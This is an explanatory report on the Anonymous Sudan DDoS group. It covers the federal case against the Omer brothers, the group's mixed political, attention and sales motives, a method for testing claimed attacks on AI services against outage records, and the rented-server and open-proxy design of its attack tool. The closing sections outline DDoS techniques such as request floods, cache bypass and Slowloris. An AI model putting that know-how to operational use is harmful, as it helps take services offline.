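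Harm to patients may be harder to prove. Prosecutors charged Ahmed Omer with attempting to cause, and knowingly and recklessly causing, serious injury or death, but the indictment does not identify anyone who was hurt or explain how a flood of requests to public web pages disrupted emergency care. Prosecutors say only that the attack affected "multiple systems". They may not have to find an injured patient, because the law also covers attempts, but they would then have to prove what he intended.

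This charge carries the possible life sentence. Krebs on Security (2024) links that sentence to attacks that allegedly sought to kill people, and describes the attack on Israel's alert apps alongside the one on the hospital. But the alert apps appear only in the conspiracy charge, which has a much lower maximum sentence. Martin Estrada, then the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, said a conviction would be the first in the United States for a cybercrime tied to physical harm, according to CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang*.

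### 35,000 attacks and $10 million

According to Peterson, the tool's database showed that its users had launched more than 35,000 attacks in about a year. Those users included paying customers, and the total presumably includes the FBI's own tests. But press reports often attribute all of the attacks to the brothers themselves. CBS News, for instance, wrote that prosecutors accused them of carrying out that many in a year.

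The number of customers is also uncertain. Axios' *Feds unmask duo running one of the most prolific hacker gangs* suggests that more than 100 outsiders used the tool, but Peterson's count of more than 100 users includes the group's administrators. The Record reports that Amazon, which helped the investigation, put the number of customers in the dozens.

The total still works out at nearly 100 attacks a day. Many were probably repeated commands against the same target, so the number of victims was much smaller; CBS News refers to hundreds of organisations. Anonymous Sudan claimed hundreds of attacks on its channels, so it never publicly claimed the great majority of the entries.

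The Justice Department put the damage to American victims at more than $10 million. Neither the affidavit nor the indictment breaks this figure down by company. Microsoft and PayPal employees told Peterson that their companies had each lost millions, so those two may account for much of the total. There is no published estimate for OpenAI or xAI.

### The charges and what they can prove

Both brothers face one count of conspiracy to damage protected computers, a legal term that covers ordinary commercial servers. Alaa Omer faces at most five years in prison. Only Ahmed Omer faces the three counts over Microsoft, the games company Riot Games and Cedars-Sinai. On the Microsoft and Riot Games counts, prosecutors allege a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, a threshold Microsoft far exceeded if it did lose millions. They list extortion among the aims of the conspiracy but did not charge it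 as a separate crime, despite the $1 million demand.

The indictment repeatedly attributes attacks to "defendant Ahmed Omer or another co-conspirator", including those on Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and Cedars-Sinai. This wording matters little for a conspiracy charge, because an act by any member can advance the shared plan. But on the three counts against Ahmed Omer alone, prosecutors would have to show why he is personally responsible even if someone else launched the attack.

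No defence lawyer has challenged either document. Peterson needed only to convince a judge of probable cause for an arrest, and the grand jury needed only to find enough evidence to bring charges, while a conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In announcing an unrelated DDoS case, the U.S. Department of Justice (2025) calls a criminal complaint "merely an allegation" and notes that defendants are presumed innocent.

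The documents are still useful because outsiders can check parts of them. Microsoft had confirmed the June attacks nine months before Peterson swore the affidavit, and PayPal had reached its own conclusion about who attacked it. Other parts, such as the private messages and the interviews, depend on evidence the government has not released in full. An omission from the affidavit proves very little, since Peterson states that it leaves out much of what the investigation found. For example, the FBI could have detailed logs of the OpenAI attack that it had no need to describe.

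### Custody and the state of the case

Estrada told the Washington Post, in the report that Stars and Stripes carried, that authorities outside the United States had arrested the brothers in March 2024 and that both were still in custody that October. He would not name the country or say whether the United States would seek their extradition. The Justice Department would not confirm the arrests to The Record. Estrada also said investigators had found no sign of outside financial support for the group.

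In 2025 and 2026, neither prosecutors nor the press appear to have reported an extradition, a plea or a trial date in the case, number 2:24-cr-00614 in the federal court for central California. It is unclear whether the brothers are still in custody.

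## Attackers' statements and their motives

Anonymous Sudan gave political or religious reasons for many of its attacks, but it also demanded money from victims and sold attacks to customers. Readers can check its stated reasons against its choice of targets and the private messages that the US Department of Justice quotes in the indictment.

### The reasons the group gave

In January 2023 Anonymous Sudan promised to attack any country that opposed Sudan, and several later campaigns fit that promise. It presented the June attacks on Microsoft as a response to American talk of intervening in Sudan. In July it claimed more than a week of attacks on Kenyan government services, hospitals, universities and media. Peterson reports that it did so because Kenya had questioned the Sudanese government's sovereignty. In March 2024 it claimed an attack on an Egyptian telecom network and said Egypt should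 punish people who insulted Sudanese on social media. The BBC's *Anonymous Sudan hacks X to put pressure on Elon Musk over Starlink* reports a different reason for the attack on Musk's social network X. A member called Hofa said the civil war kept interrupting the internet in Sudan and the group wanted to draw attention to it.

The group gave Israel and the war in Gaza as its reasons for other attacks, including those on Israeli rocket-alert apps and the Cedars-Sinai hospital. In October 2023 it claimed attacks on CNN, the Washington Post and other news outlets, after its spokesperson Crush threatened Western media that published "false propaganda".

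The group also objected to sexual content. It said it had attacked Netflix over LGBTQ+ content in its films, and it made similar complaints about OnlyFans, Tumblr and Reddit. But it attacked Hulu, a rival service, on the same day as Netflix, and prosecutors quote an almost identical boast about Hulu with no complaint about its films.

The group treated being American as reason enough to attack many of its targets. It called its attack on Riot Games part of a campaign against American companies "of all sorts". After claiming attacks on Tumblr and the photo site Flickr, it wrote that any American company could be a target. This reason is too broad to explain why the group chose one company over another.

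### Ransom demands and adverts

The group demanded $1 million from Microsoft on the same day that it posted about Sudan. The payment would not have helped Sudan, so the group was offering to drop its political campaign against Microsoft for money.

The attack on Archive of Our Own (AO3), a fan-fiction site run by a non-profit, is even harder to reconcile with the group's stated reason. In July 2023 the group wrote that it opposed "all forms of degeneracy" and that AO3 was full of it. The next day it demanded $30,000 in bitcoin within 24 hours and promised never to attack again if AO3 paid, Cyber Daily reported. Under those terms, the stories would have stayed online. Prosecutors quote a milder offer from the same day, in which the group proposed to negotiate a price and help with the site's defences.

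AO3 told its users not to believe the attackers. In a statement that Cyber Security Hub reproduced, it said experts thought the group was lying about its affiliation and its reasons. The ransom demand supports the doubts about its reasons, but not those about its affiliation. According to Cloudflare's *Organization for Transformative Works*, the site was offline for 28 hours in total and the group offered no proof of its claim. Prosecutors have since alleged that Ahmed Omer privately sent people screenshots of logs that showed the attack.

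On March 3, 2024, the group claimed an attack on Zain, a telecom company in Bahrain, and sought a ransom by inviting the company to "make a deal". On March 5 it announced that they had reached one and used the announcement to advertise, praising the power of its service and telling readers how to order an attack. Prosecutors quote the announcement but do not say whether Zain paid.

The group posted other adverts within days of well-known attacks. On June 2, 2023, three days before the Microsoft campaign, it recommended its own botnet, saying it had tried it and found it "very cool". On November 12, three days after claiming to have taken down Cloudflare, it offered to sell a way around Cloudflare's protection. Seven of the nine adverts that prosecutors list separately date from November 2023 or later. This suggests that sales became more important over time, although prosecutors chose which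 posts to include. According to Krebs on Security, the FBI regarded the high-profile attacks as, in effect, commercials for the service.

### Politics, attention or sales

Sincere political belief best explains the attacks that brought little obvious profit. In private messages, Ahmed Omer allegedly sought help attacking Israel's electricity company and coordinated attacks on the country's military and supreme court. During the October 2023 attack on the Jerusalem Post, the group put an insult to Israel in one of the web addresses it requested. Normally only the newspaper's engineers would see the insult, so it was a poor way to impress followers or customers.

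But politics doesn't explain the ransom demands well, or the attacks on the ride-hailing company Lyft and the gaming platform Steam. Anonymous Sudan's moral objections look especially doubtful because, according to CrowdStrike, it was willing to work with SiegedSec, a hacktivist group that campaigned for transgender rights. Sancho writes in *Understanding Hacktivists* that SiegedSec's founder claimed to be a former member of Anonymous Sudan. Crush told the BBC that Anonymous Sudan would not harm "a lot of innocents", but it had already attacked hospitals and later boasted of the attack on Cedars-Sinai.

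One private exchange casts some doubt on the group's loyalty to Sudan. On April 14, 2023, the day before the civil war began, Ahmed Omer allegedly asked an accomplice to attack all Sudanese government websites "if internet down". He may have planned to protest against an internet shutdown, which could be a patriotic motive. The accomplice agreed and then asked for cryptocurrency for that day's attack, so at least one participant wanted to be paid.

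CrowdStrike concludes that the brothers mainly wanted notoriety and attention. That fits their choice of Microsoft and ChatGPT as targets, their insistence that Microsoft and OpenAI admit they had been attacked, and the group's habit of reposting coverage. After attacking two British universities, for example, the group quoted someone else's comments on how much harm it had done. Crush said the long-term goal was to show the world that Sudanese people were skilled, which combines attention-seeking with national pride.

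A desire for attention does not explain the ransom demands well, since a secret payment brings no fame. It would also be a weak reason to attack Chad's interior ministry, because few people outside the region would notice. Almost all hacktivists want publicity, whether to advance a cause or to find customers, so evidence that the group sought attention does little to show why it wanted attention.

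A sales motive explains why the group attacked companies with strong defences, since knocking Cloudflare or Microsoft offline demonstrates a tool better than crashing a town hall's website. Prosecutors also say that the group opened a Telegram channel named after its attack tool nine days before the first political statement they quote, though it may have given the channel that name later. But attacking the FBI, the Justice Department and a hospital was bad for business, because it gave the police more reason to pursue the seller. A sales motive also doesn't explain the group's private hostility to Israel.

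Politics probably guided many of the attacks on Israel and on Sudan's neighbours, while fame and sales better explain the attacks on technology companies. The leaders may have seen no conflict between these aims.

### Studies of other hacktivist channels

Axios noted that political hackers rarely build and sell attack tools. Mixed motives are common, though, and researchers have tried to measure them from Telegram posts. One problem is that the reason a group posts for an attack may not be the reason it chose the target.

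Researchers at the security firm Orange Cyberdefense studied 3,214 messages and 6,674 claimed targets from one pro-Russian group between August 2022 and August 2024 (The Hacker News, *Hacking in name of*, 2025). They used software to find the countries mentioned in the messages, searched for keywords linked to political events, and read each matching message to confirm the connection. About 96% of the victims were in Europe. The group usually addressed a country and then listed organisations to attack there, so the individual victims mattered mainly as symbols. Attacks on Spain surged after Spanish police arrested two people with ties to the group.

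The researchers also concluded that hacktivists, like extortion gangs, justify their choice of targets after the fact. If so, matching posts to events overstates how much the events drove the attacks. Keywords also favour the events researchers already have in mind, and political events are so frequent that attackers can find a plausible pretext in almost any week.

In *Modern Approach to Attributing Hacktivist Groups*, Cohen (2025) collected about 20,000 messages from 35 accounts on Telegram and X, used software to cluster those with similar meanings, and had a GPT model name each cluster's theme from its typical words. Many of the themes concerned the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, which is unsurprising because Cohen had chosen accounts that might have state backing. The method identifies what hacktivist groups talk about, which may not be what they want.

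Kaspersky's *Signal in the noise* (2025) covers more groups, drawing on over 11,000 posts from more than 120 groups, but concentrates on those that target the Middle East and North Africa. Reports of completed attacks made up 58% of the content with hashtags, and 61% of those attacks were DDoS. These figures show how much of the activity consists of claiming credit, but are weaker evidence of why the groups want it.

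A University of Tartu thesis, *Telegram-based Russian hacktivism as a new phenomenon*, tests the attention motive more directly. It compares over 20,000 claimed attacks with more than 5,500 media articles in 16 EU countries. Attacks generally rose with coverage, but not consistently. In Germany and Slovenia, coverage came before an increase in attacks, which is consistent with publicity attracting hackers. But a political event, such as a government sending weapons to Ukraine, could also prompt both the coverage and the attacks without either causing the other.

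Money matters in some of these groups too. NoName057(16) offers its volunteers up to $1,200 in cryptocurrency for successful attacks, according to Aalto University's *‘Gamified’ DDoS attacks wage psychological warfare against NATO states, finds study*. Ordinary participants seem to earn far less. The Moscow Times' *Pro-Russian Hacker Group Gamifies Cyberattacks on Europe With Crypto Rewards* (2026) gives an example in which 500,000 successful requests in a day earn tokens worth about $1.20. The group also awards military ranks, and its adverts promise easy money and a chance to help Russia. Such small payments probably attract people who already like the cause or the game, so the organisers and the volunteers may have different motives.

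Interviews can reveal more about individuals' motives. *Understanding Cyberhacktivist Radicalisation* (Belkin, 2026) describes a study of 28 hacktivists, all of whom said they had needed to believe they could make a difference before they first took part. Belkin adds that this belief leads to action when something offends a person's moral values. People who agree to such interviews may be more idealistic than those who refuse, and they have an interest in presenting themselves as idealistic. Belkin also warns that sensational reports of unconfirmed attacks make hacktivism look more effective and so encourage people to join.

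### AI as a symbol and AI as a grievance

Hackers can attack an AI company as a symbol or because they object to its technology. Someone who attacks OpenAI because it is American, for example, could attack an American bank for the same reason. Objections to the technology include complaints about a chatbot's answers and opposition to military uses of AI.

Anonymous Sudan's post about OpenAI, which Paganini reproduces, combined the two. It listed four reasons:

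- OpenAI cooperated with Israel, and its chief executive had met Israeli officials and wanted to invest more there.
- Weapons developers and intelligence agencies used AI, and Israel used it to oppress Palestinians.
- OpenAI was an American company.
- ChatGPT was biased towards Israel and against Palestinians.

The complaints about nationality and Israeli ties could apply to companies in any industry. The complaint about bias and the later demand that OpenAI change ChatGPT's views both concern the product. The complaint about weapons concerns AI in general, and the post did not accuse OpenAI of supplying them.

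The symbolic reasons probably mattered more in the group's choice of OpenAI. Prosecutors allege that between November 2 and November 9, 2023, the group attacked Yahoo News, PayPal, the retailer Target, OpenAI and Cloudflare. OpenAI fits this list of well-known American companies, and the group could have added its complaints about AI afterwards. The group also showed no general opposition to AI, since it wanted a chatbot that treated its cause more favourably. NullBulge, which claimed to defend artists against AI, had a clearer grievance about the technology.

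Knowing attackers' motives can help predict attacks. If hackers choose AI companies as national symbols, attacks should increase during wars, whatever the companies' products do. Infosecurity Magazine's *The New Hacktivists* reports that the security firm Radware recorded 1,128 DDoS attacks claimed on Telegram during the 2026 war with Iran, mostly against countries allied with the United States and Israel. An American AI company could become a target in such a campaign without having done anything new. Grievances about AI could also lead to attacks in peacetime, and changes to a product might provoke or prevent them.

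### Lawful opposition to AI

Most ways of opposing AI, such as demonstrating or campaigning against a data centre, don't involve attacking computers. A company that treats all activism as a threat can overlook this difference.

In September 2026 Boguslaw reported in the *American Prospect* that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. Boguslaw cited a podcast in which Anthropic security staff described an executive's trip to a city where activists were planning a protest. A monitoring company warned the staff that the protest would start early, and they took the executive to the hotel by another route. Boguslaw also quoted a job advert for an intelligence specialist who would investigate threats including terrorism, crime and "activism". Anthropic did not answer the *Prospect*'s request for comment.

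Anthropic describes the work in broader, less pointed terms. In its advert for a related post, *Enterprise Threat Intelligence Lead, Global Safety, Intelligence & Security*, the company says its security team protects its people, facilities and operations. It also lists activism among the threats to track, alongside terrorism, crime and state espionage, without distinguishing lawful protest from sabotage. The company told the Wall Street Journal in July that it tracked "concerning behavior over time" to notice escalation early.

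Boguslaw calls this a "pre-crime" approach, but the examples in the article differ greatly. Steering an executive around a demonstration does the protesters little harm. Anthropic also reported a man to the police after he told its chatbot Claude that he had bought a rifle and had the chief executive "in his sights". He later said he was joking, but a possible threat to kill someone is very different from a protest. The adverts' unqualified use of "activism" is stronger evidence for Boguslaw's concern, because the word could cover people who have threatened nobody. A legal expert in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* warned that as AI companies become more hated, they will face more pressure to report people whom the police should not be targeting.

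None of the incidents in Boguslaw's article is a cyberattack. Listing them together with DDoS attacks would exaggerate the threat from hacktivists and make critics of AI look responsible for attacks such as those by Anonymous Sudan, which did not oppose AI itself.

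## Checking claimed attacks against outage records

The January edition of IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) lists 24 official incidents at Anthropic that month, totaling about 89 hours, and 14 at OpenAI, totaling about 45. If none overlapped, Anthropic had an incident open for about 12% of the month and OpenAI for about 6%. At that rate, a claim against Anthropic posted at a random moment would have coincided with a real incident about one time in eight, and a group could have ensured a match by checking the status page first.

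Readers can test a claim by comparing when the group made it with when the outage began, checking whether the group announced the attack beforehand, and working out which component failed. They can then consult independent measurements and the provider's explanation, and look for another cause that fits equally well.

### From the first post to the cause

An outage can begin before the company logs it. On September 3, 2026, a routing error began keeping some users out of ChatGPT at about 14:43 Universal Time, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* says OpenAI logged the incident at 14:58. If a group had claimed responsibility at 14:50, someone using the later time could have thought the group had predicted the outage.

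A threat made before an outage is much better evidence than a claim made afterwards, but only if it names a target and a time. An open-ended threat against a large service will eventually be followed by some outage, whoever causes it. In July 2023 Anonymous Sudan told PayPal that it had "an appointment with you soon". The next attack on PayPal that the US Department of Justice lists came in November, three and a half months later. The group posted "Coming soon, Google" on September 22, 2023, and allegedly used its server to attack Google the same day, but prosecutors do not say that Google went down. Groups can also edit or delete Telegram posts, so a copy that someone else saved before the outage is better evidence than a screenshot from the group.

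The component that failed can show whether a claimed attack makes sense. OpenAI (2026) reported that on July 21, 2026, some people could not log in to ChatGPT, but those already signed in could carry on and the models kept working. A flood of login requests might have had the same effect, but the cause was unintended maintenance by an infrastructure provider, which disrupted a database behind the login system. OpenAI (2026) traced half an hour of errors on March 4, mostly in its API, to an internal scheduler rather than the login system. The scheduler ran a large batch of queued tasks at once, which reduced the capacity available to several models.

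Evidence of which components failed is often more useful for spotting exaggeration than for identifying an attacker. During its attack on the Jerusalem Post, Anonymous Sudan posted that all the newspaper's articles "have been deleted", but a flood of requests can only make articles unreachable, not delete them.

The provider's post-mortem, a written explanation published after the repair, is usually the most informative source because the provider can see its own logs. But the provider also has an interest in how the outage is explained. Microsoft did not mention an attack in its first review of its June 2023 Azure outage, so a vague reference to a technical issue is only weak evidence against an attack. A post-mortem is more convincing if the provider identifies a particular change and reports that the service recovered when engineers reversed it.

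OpenAI (2026) gave such an explanation for July 14, when a routing change sent ChatGPT's web traffic to too few machines. The machines became overloaded, and requests timed out for about 40 minutes until engineers restored the old settings. This would have looked much like a DDoS attack to users. OpenAI (2026) also reported that a faulty configuration update disrupted ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex twice on July 25, with about an hour and a half between disruptions. An outsider could easily have mistaken this for an attack that stopped and then resumed.

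Even a true report that DDoS defences were active does not prove an attack. OpenAI (2026) describes an outage on July 23 that began when an infrastructure provider's maintenance system removed network routes from more equipment than intended. Services started to recover after about three and a half hours. Then the provider's automatic DDoS protections activated in several regions and dropped traffic, causing a second wave of errors that lasted until the afternoon. OpenAI's engineers had to get some of the protections lifted. The post-mortem mentions no attack, so the defences seem to have reacted to the disruption or the recovery.

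### What the monitoring tools measure

Anonymous Sudan regularly posted Check-Host reports as proof of its claimed attacks. Check-Host tests an address from servers in several countries. A report shows that a page was unreachable from some places at a particular time, but not why. A crashed server, a broken filter and a flood of traffic can all produce the same result. If a site blocks Check-Host's servers, it may look offline while its customers are using it normally.

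The person who runs a Check-Host test chooses which page to test and when, so even a brief attack can produce a report. Anonymous Sudan had one to post after its July 2023 attack on PayPal, which it described as a 30-second test. Attackers also send the reports to each other. In April 2023, an accomplice sent Ahmed Omer one as evidence that a Sudanese government website was offline. The timestamp may be the most useful part for an investigator because it shows when somebody was testing the page.

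Downdetector counts complaints from users and compares them with the usual number. It often detects a problem before the provider acknowledges it, but users may blame a chatbot for a fault in their own connection or at a shared supplier. News of an outage can also prompt more complaints. The number depends heavily on how people use a service. For example, complaints about Microsoft's Copilot cluster on weekdays, according to IEEE ComSoc.

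Comparing services is harder still, because the count of disruption days that IEEE ComSoc reports measures each service against its own median. A service that normally attracts few complaints can reach the threshold with far fewer than ChatGPT would need. ChatGPT had some of the largest spikes in the number of complaints, but only two disruption days in the first quarter of 2026.

NetBlocks can detect that a telecom company has gone offline or that a country is blocking a website. It is less useful when a chatbot's servers are reachable but return an error for every question. During an outage at Donald Trump's social network Truth Social in June 2025, NetBlocks said the problem was international and unrelated to national disruptions or filtering, WJBC reports. That ruled out censorship in one country, but it did not show whether the cause was an attack or a surge in visitors. Trump had just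 announced strikes on Iran, which could have led to either.

Status pages contain what the provider chooses to publish. IsDown's *AI Systems Status Report* (2026) for February warns that providers have their own rules for reporting incidents, so a longer list may mean more openness rather than worse service. The January edition shows no official incidents for xAI, DeepSeek or Google's Gemini, though it would be surprising if all three had run perfectly for a month. Entries can also leave out the cause of an incident. OpenAI's updates for September 3, 2026 say that it was investigating an issue, had applied a mitigation and had resolved the issue, but they don't give a cause.

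Published uptime figures can't be compared directly with lists of incidents either. Notebookcheck converts the companies' figures for the 90 days to early September 2026 into about 8 hours of downtime for ChatGPT and 13 for Claude's website. IsDown counted 45 hours for OpenAI in January alone. The periods differ, but much of the gap is probably because IsDown counts the whole time an incident is open, even if most users can still get answers.

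### How much a claim should change the estimate

Bayes' theorem shows how much a group's claim of responsibility should raise the probability that an attack caused an outage. Suppose, for illustration, that attacks cause 5% of a service's outages and one group carries out all of those attacks. The group claims responsibility for 80% of the outages it causes and 20% of the other outages.

Out of 2,000 outages, the group would claim 80 of the 100 caused by attacks and 380 of the 1,900 with other causes. Only 80 of its 460 claims would therefore be true. A claim would raise the probability that an outage was an attack from 5% to about 17%, so it would still probably be false.

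Now suppose the group announces half of its attacks in advance, and that an announcement also happens to precede 1% of the other outages. Announcements would then precede 50 attacks and 19 outages with other causes, so about 72% of the outages that followed an announcement would be attacks.

The same calculation is quicker with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if there was an attack ÷ chance of the evidence if there was not)

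The odds start at 1 to 19. A claim after the fact multiplies them by 0.80 ÷ 0.20, or 4, while an advance announcement multiplies them by 0.50 ÷ 0.01, or 50.

The second result depends heavily on the 1% figure. If the group threatened the service on one random day in thirty, about 3.3% of ordinary outages would fall on a threatened day by chance, and the probability of an attack would be about 44%. A threat to attack "soon" could provide almost no evidence of an attack.

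The result also depends on the share of all outages that attacks cause. If that share were only 1%, a claim made afterwards would raise the probability that an attack caused a given outage to about 4%, and an advance announcement would raise it to about 34%. The true share for AI services is unknown, and it presumably rises during a war or a campaign against a particular company.

Multiplying the odds again for every item in a group's post would also be a mistake. Once a website is down, anyone can produce a claim, a Downdetector chart and a Check-Host report within minutes, so the three are not independent evidence that the group attacked it.

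### Facebook and a telecom company in Chad

On March 5, 2024, Anonymous Sudan posted a screenshot indicating that Facebook's services were down. Facebook was having an outage, but a third party told Peterson that internal problems had caused it, not a DDoS attack. That evidence is second-hand, but Facebook's owner, Meta, also publicly blamed a technical issue. The indictment lists no attack on Facebook, though its list is incomplete.

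Peterson does not quote an explicit claim of responsibility for the Facebook outage. The group may have left readers to infer that it was responsible. It had a commercial reason to do so, since it also posted adverts that day for its attack tool at $150 a day. Anyone applying the procedure at the time would have found a real outage, a screenshot and a plausible internal cause, which together are weak evidence of an attack.

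The January 2024 outage at Sudatchad, a telecom provider in Chad, was different because Anonymous Sudan allegedly sent NetBlocks two emails to get it to support the group's claim. NetBlocks replied to the first with a link to its own post, which included a graph indicating that Sudatchad had been cut off completely. Only the second email, supposedly from a journalist, named Anonymous Sudan.

The graph is good evidence that Sudatchad went offline, which makes the group's claim more credible. But connectivity data cannot show who was responsible. If NetBlocks had repeated the name from the email, reporters might have cited its post as confirmation of the group's claim, even though the name also came from the group. Prosecutors quote the group's boast about Sudatchad but, unlike for many other targets, do not separately allege that the group's server launched the attack.

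### The overlapping outages of September 3, 2026

Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the same morning, but the timings make a coordinated attack less likely. According to CircleID, Claude's errors began at about 13:23 Universal Time and Grok's at 13:30. ChatGPT's routing error began more than an hour later.

The companies also gave different causes. Xinhua reports that Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue and OpenAI blamed a routing error. SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Claude and Grok failed seven minutes apart, which could fit a shared supplier or facility, although neither company confirmed one. ChatGPT failed later, so a separate fault is more likely there.

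The early reports had much less evidence. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) relied on Downdetector for the three outages and mentioned reported problems with Gemini, for which Google had issued no notice. Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* dates the rise in Gemini complaints to between about 14:45 and 15:15 Universal Time. That period almost exactly matches the 34 minutes between the start of ChatGPT's incident and OpenAI's mitigation.

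ChatGPT users may have switched to Gemini and overloaded it, or people may have complained about the wrong service. Some outside programs that used Gemini's API also failed, and mistaken complaints don't explain those failures as easily. Google's service history nonetheless listed no incident. Amazon's cloud, Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare showed no broad outage that could explain the problems at all four services.

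None of the companies reported hostile traffic. OpenAI's explanation makes an attack on ChatGPT unlikely, while Anthropic's "infrastructure issue" is vague enough that it could in principle include one. A group that claimed all three outages would still need to explain why they started at different times and why one began in a Memphis computing centre.

### Recent claims against AI services

The table grades separately whether an attack happened and whether the claimant carried it out. "Very likely" means that the target reported an attack and outside evidence supports the report. "Possible" means that the records fit both the claim and another explanation. "Unsupported" means that there is little evidence besides the claim itself. The table includes the social network X because it also carries Grok.

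| Outage | Claimant | An attack occurred | The claimant did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, January 23, 2025 | 22C and PalachPro | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| DeepSeek, late January 2025 | None established | Very likely | Not applicable |
| X, March 10, 2025 | Dark Storm Team | Very likely | Possible |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, March 16, 2026 | 313 Team | Possible | Possible |
| OpenAI, May 22, 2026 | Cyber Av3ngers | Unsupported | Unsupported |

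In January 2025, Mash, a Russian news channel on Telegram, publicized a claim that a hacking group called 22C and an operator called PalachPro had attacked ChatGPT. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Hacker Group Claims Responsibility for ChatGPT Global Outage* reports that PalachPro said the motive was the use of ChatGPT to find Russian military positions in satellite images. OpenAI acknowledged higher error rates but blamed technical issues and did not confirm an attack.

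The original text of RT's *Hackers say ChatGPT attack aimed at Ukrainian military* places the hackers' claim after the outage. The Russian state broadcaster first wrote in its headline that the hackers "claim they attacked ChatGPT". Within about 20 hours it had changed the headline to treat the attack as fact, but made the opening sentence more cautious. Neither version adds evidence that the attack took place.

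In DeepSeek's case, by contrast, there is good evidence of an attack but no established claimant. On January 27, 2025, the Chinese company said that large-scale malicious attacks had forced it to limit new registrations, though existing users could still log in. Researchers at the Chinese security firm QiAnXin observed DDoS attacks on DeepSeek that month and reported that two botnets, HailBot and RapperBot, joined in on January 30. Their observations support DeepSeek's account but don't show who ordered the attacks or how much of the disruption they caused. DeepSeek had just become hugely popular, so a rush of new users could have caused some of it.

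X suffered repeated outages on March 10, 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, said a massive cyberattack caused them and later pointed to internet addresses in the area of Ukraine. If a botnet sent the traffic, those addresses are weak evidence of who was behind it. Dark Storm Team, a pro-Palestinian group, claimed the attack on Telegram and posted Check-Host links.

In August 2025, Krebs on Security linked the outage to RapperBot while reporting charges against the botnet's alleged operator. This strengthens the case that an attack took place but does not establish whether Dark Storm was responsible. RapperBot's operators allegedly sold attacks to customers, so Dark Storm could have hired the botnet or claimed an attack that another customer ordered. RapperBot's appearance in the DeepSeek case also does not connect the two attacks, since different customers could have ordered them.

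The 313 Team's claim against Microsoft is harder to judge. Attack of the Fanboy's *Pro-Iran hackers gloat about Microsoft chaos* reports that the group claimed to have shut down Microsoft 365 completely for five hours and later to have extended the attack for five more. This appears to refer to the outage of March 16, 2026. According to Microsoft's notice, copied in the University of Memphis' *Some users may be unable to access Office.com or Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026), the web sign-in pages were failing but people could still reach Copilot through its apps, so the claim of a complete shutdown was exaggerated.

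Microsoft said that part of its infrastructure was not processing traffic efficiently. The AI-generated summary in IsDown's *Some users may have been unable to access Office.com* (2026) attributes the incident to high traffic that overwhelmed the infrastructure. Copilot's web pages recovered after about four and a half hours, close to the five hours the group first claimed, but Office.com had trouble for longer. That explanation is consistent with an attack, ordinary demand or a fault that left too few machines to handle a normal load. Microsoft did not mention an attack, but this is only weak evidence against the claim because the company was slow to acknowledge the June 2023 attack.

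The 313 Team's claim a month later to have attacked Bluesky had better support, because it-daily reports that Bluesky confirmed an attack. That makes the group somewhat more credible as an attacker, but it doesn't show that the group also hit Microsoft in March.

The May 2026 claim against OpenAI has the least supporting evidence. TechnoSports' *OpenAI Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Cyber Av3ngers claimed responsibility for disrupting OpenAI's services on May 22. No known statement from OpenAI or independent measurement supports the claim. Such an attack would also be unusual for the group, which is best known for tampering with industrial controllers, though a DDoS attack is much easier to carry out. The claim may also have come from someone else, since anyone can post under a well-known name.

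## Network evidence on rented servers, proxies and botnets

Anonymous Sudan sold its attack tool as a botnet under various names over time, including Skynet, Godzilla and InfraShutdown. Peterson treats them as one tool. When the FBI's cooperating witness asked whether the seller was offering access to Skynet or Godzilla, the seller replied "all same". The word "botnet" was misleading because nobody had hijacked the machines that sent traffic to the group's victims.

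### A control server, rented servers and open proxies

The government described the tool as having three layers, according to Krebs on Security. Operators and customers gave orders on a control server. Rented cloud servers carried out the orders, reaching the victim through open proxies, whose owners had no connection to the group.

Accounts differ on what the proxies did. Krebs on Security writes that the cloud servers forwarded instructions to the proxies, which then sent the attack data. Amazon says the attacks started on the rented servers, which its staff call "proxy drivers", and the proxies only relayed them. Amazon's account makes more technical sense because an open proxy forwards what it receives and cannot carry out instructions. Amazon describes the proxies as thousands of machines, typically misconfigured web servers, that almost anyone could use.

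The group wrote some of its own software to coordinate the servers. The US Department of Justice describes Alaa Omer's code as a "websocket" system. A websocket is a connection that stays open, so either machine can send a message at any time. This would have let the group send an order to many servers at once.

With this design, the group did not have to infect devices and keep control of them, but it depended on hosting companies. In February 2023 Ahmed Omer allegedly asked someone else to attack a CIA website because his own servers had "got ban[ned]". The capacity of the rented servers' connections also limited how much traffic the group could send in an attack.

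Free proxies may not always have been enough for the group. Prosecutors cite an October 15, 2023 email in which a member asked an apparent proxy seller for as many Israeli IP addresses as possible, with unlimited bandwidth. The group was attacking Israeli websites that month and may have needed local addresses because the sites had started blocking foreign traffic.

### How Amazon traced the servers

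A victim's logs show the address of the last machine in the chain, which in these attacks was a proxy. Peterson writes that victims could often see only the proxies. A victim who complained to a proxy's owner would reach someone who had misconfigured a web server and probably knew nothing about the attack.

Amazon was in a better position because the group attacked several of its cloud customers. Its employees told Peterson that the attacking devices showed no sign of compromise and that their owners had configured them to forward certain kinds of traffic automatically. From June 2023 Amazon also tracked the group with MadPot, its internal threat-intelligence tool, and identified the hosting companies whose servers were driving the proxies. It alerted those companies when it saw the servers launch attacks.

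Amazon does not explain how MadPot made the connection. One common method is to run decoy machines that look like open proxies. If an attacker sends traffic through a decoy, the decoy's owner can see the address of the server that sent it.

Server addresses do not identify the person renting the servers. But the FBI had the control server's records, so the government did not have to rely on Amazon's traffic data alone.

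### Why modest traffic hurt large companies

Microsoft described three kinds of Layer 7 attack after the June 2023 campaign. One was a flood of millions of requests from IP addresses around the world. For each encrypted request, the server may have to set up a secure connection and prepare a response, which uses up its processing power and memory.

In another method, which Microsoft calls cache bypass, attackers request pages that the outer network has not stored. That network then has to pass each request to the company's own servers, which it normally shields from most of the load. The last method, Slowloris, needs very little traffic. The attacker requests something and then accepts the answer very slowly or not at all, while the server keeps the connection open and the answer in memory.
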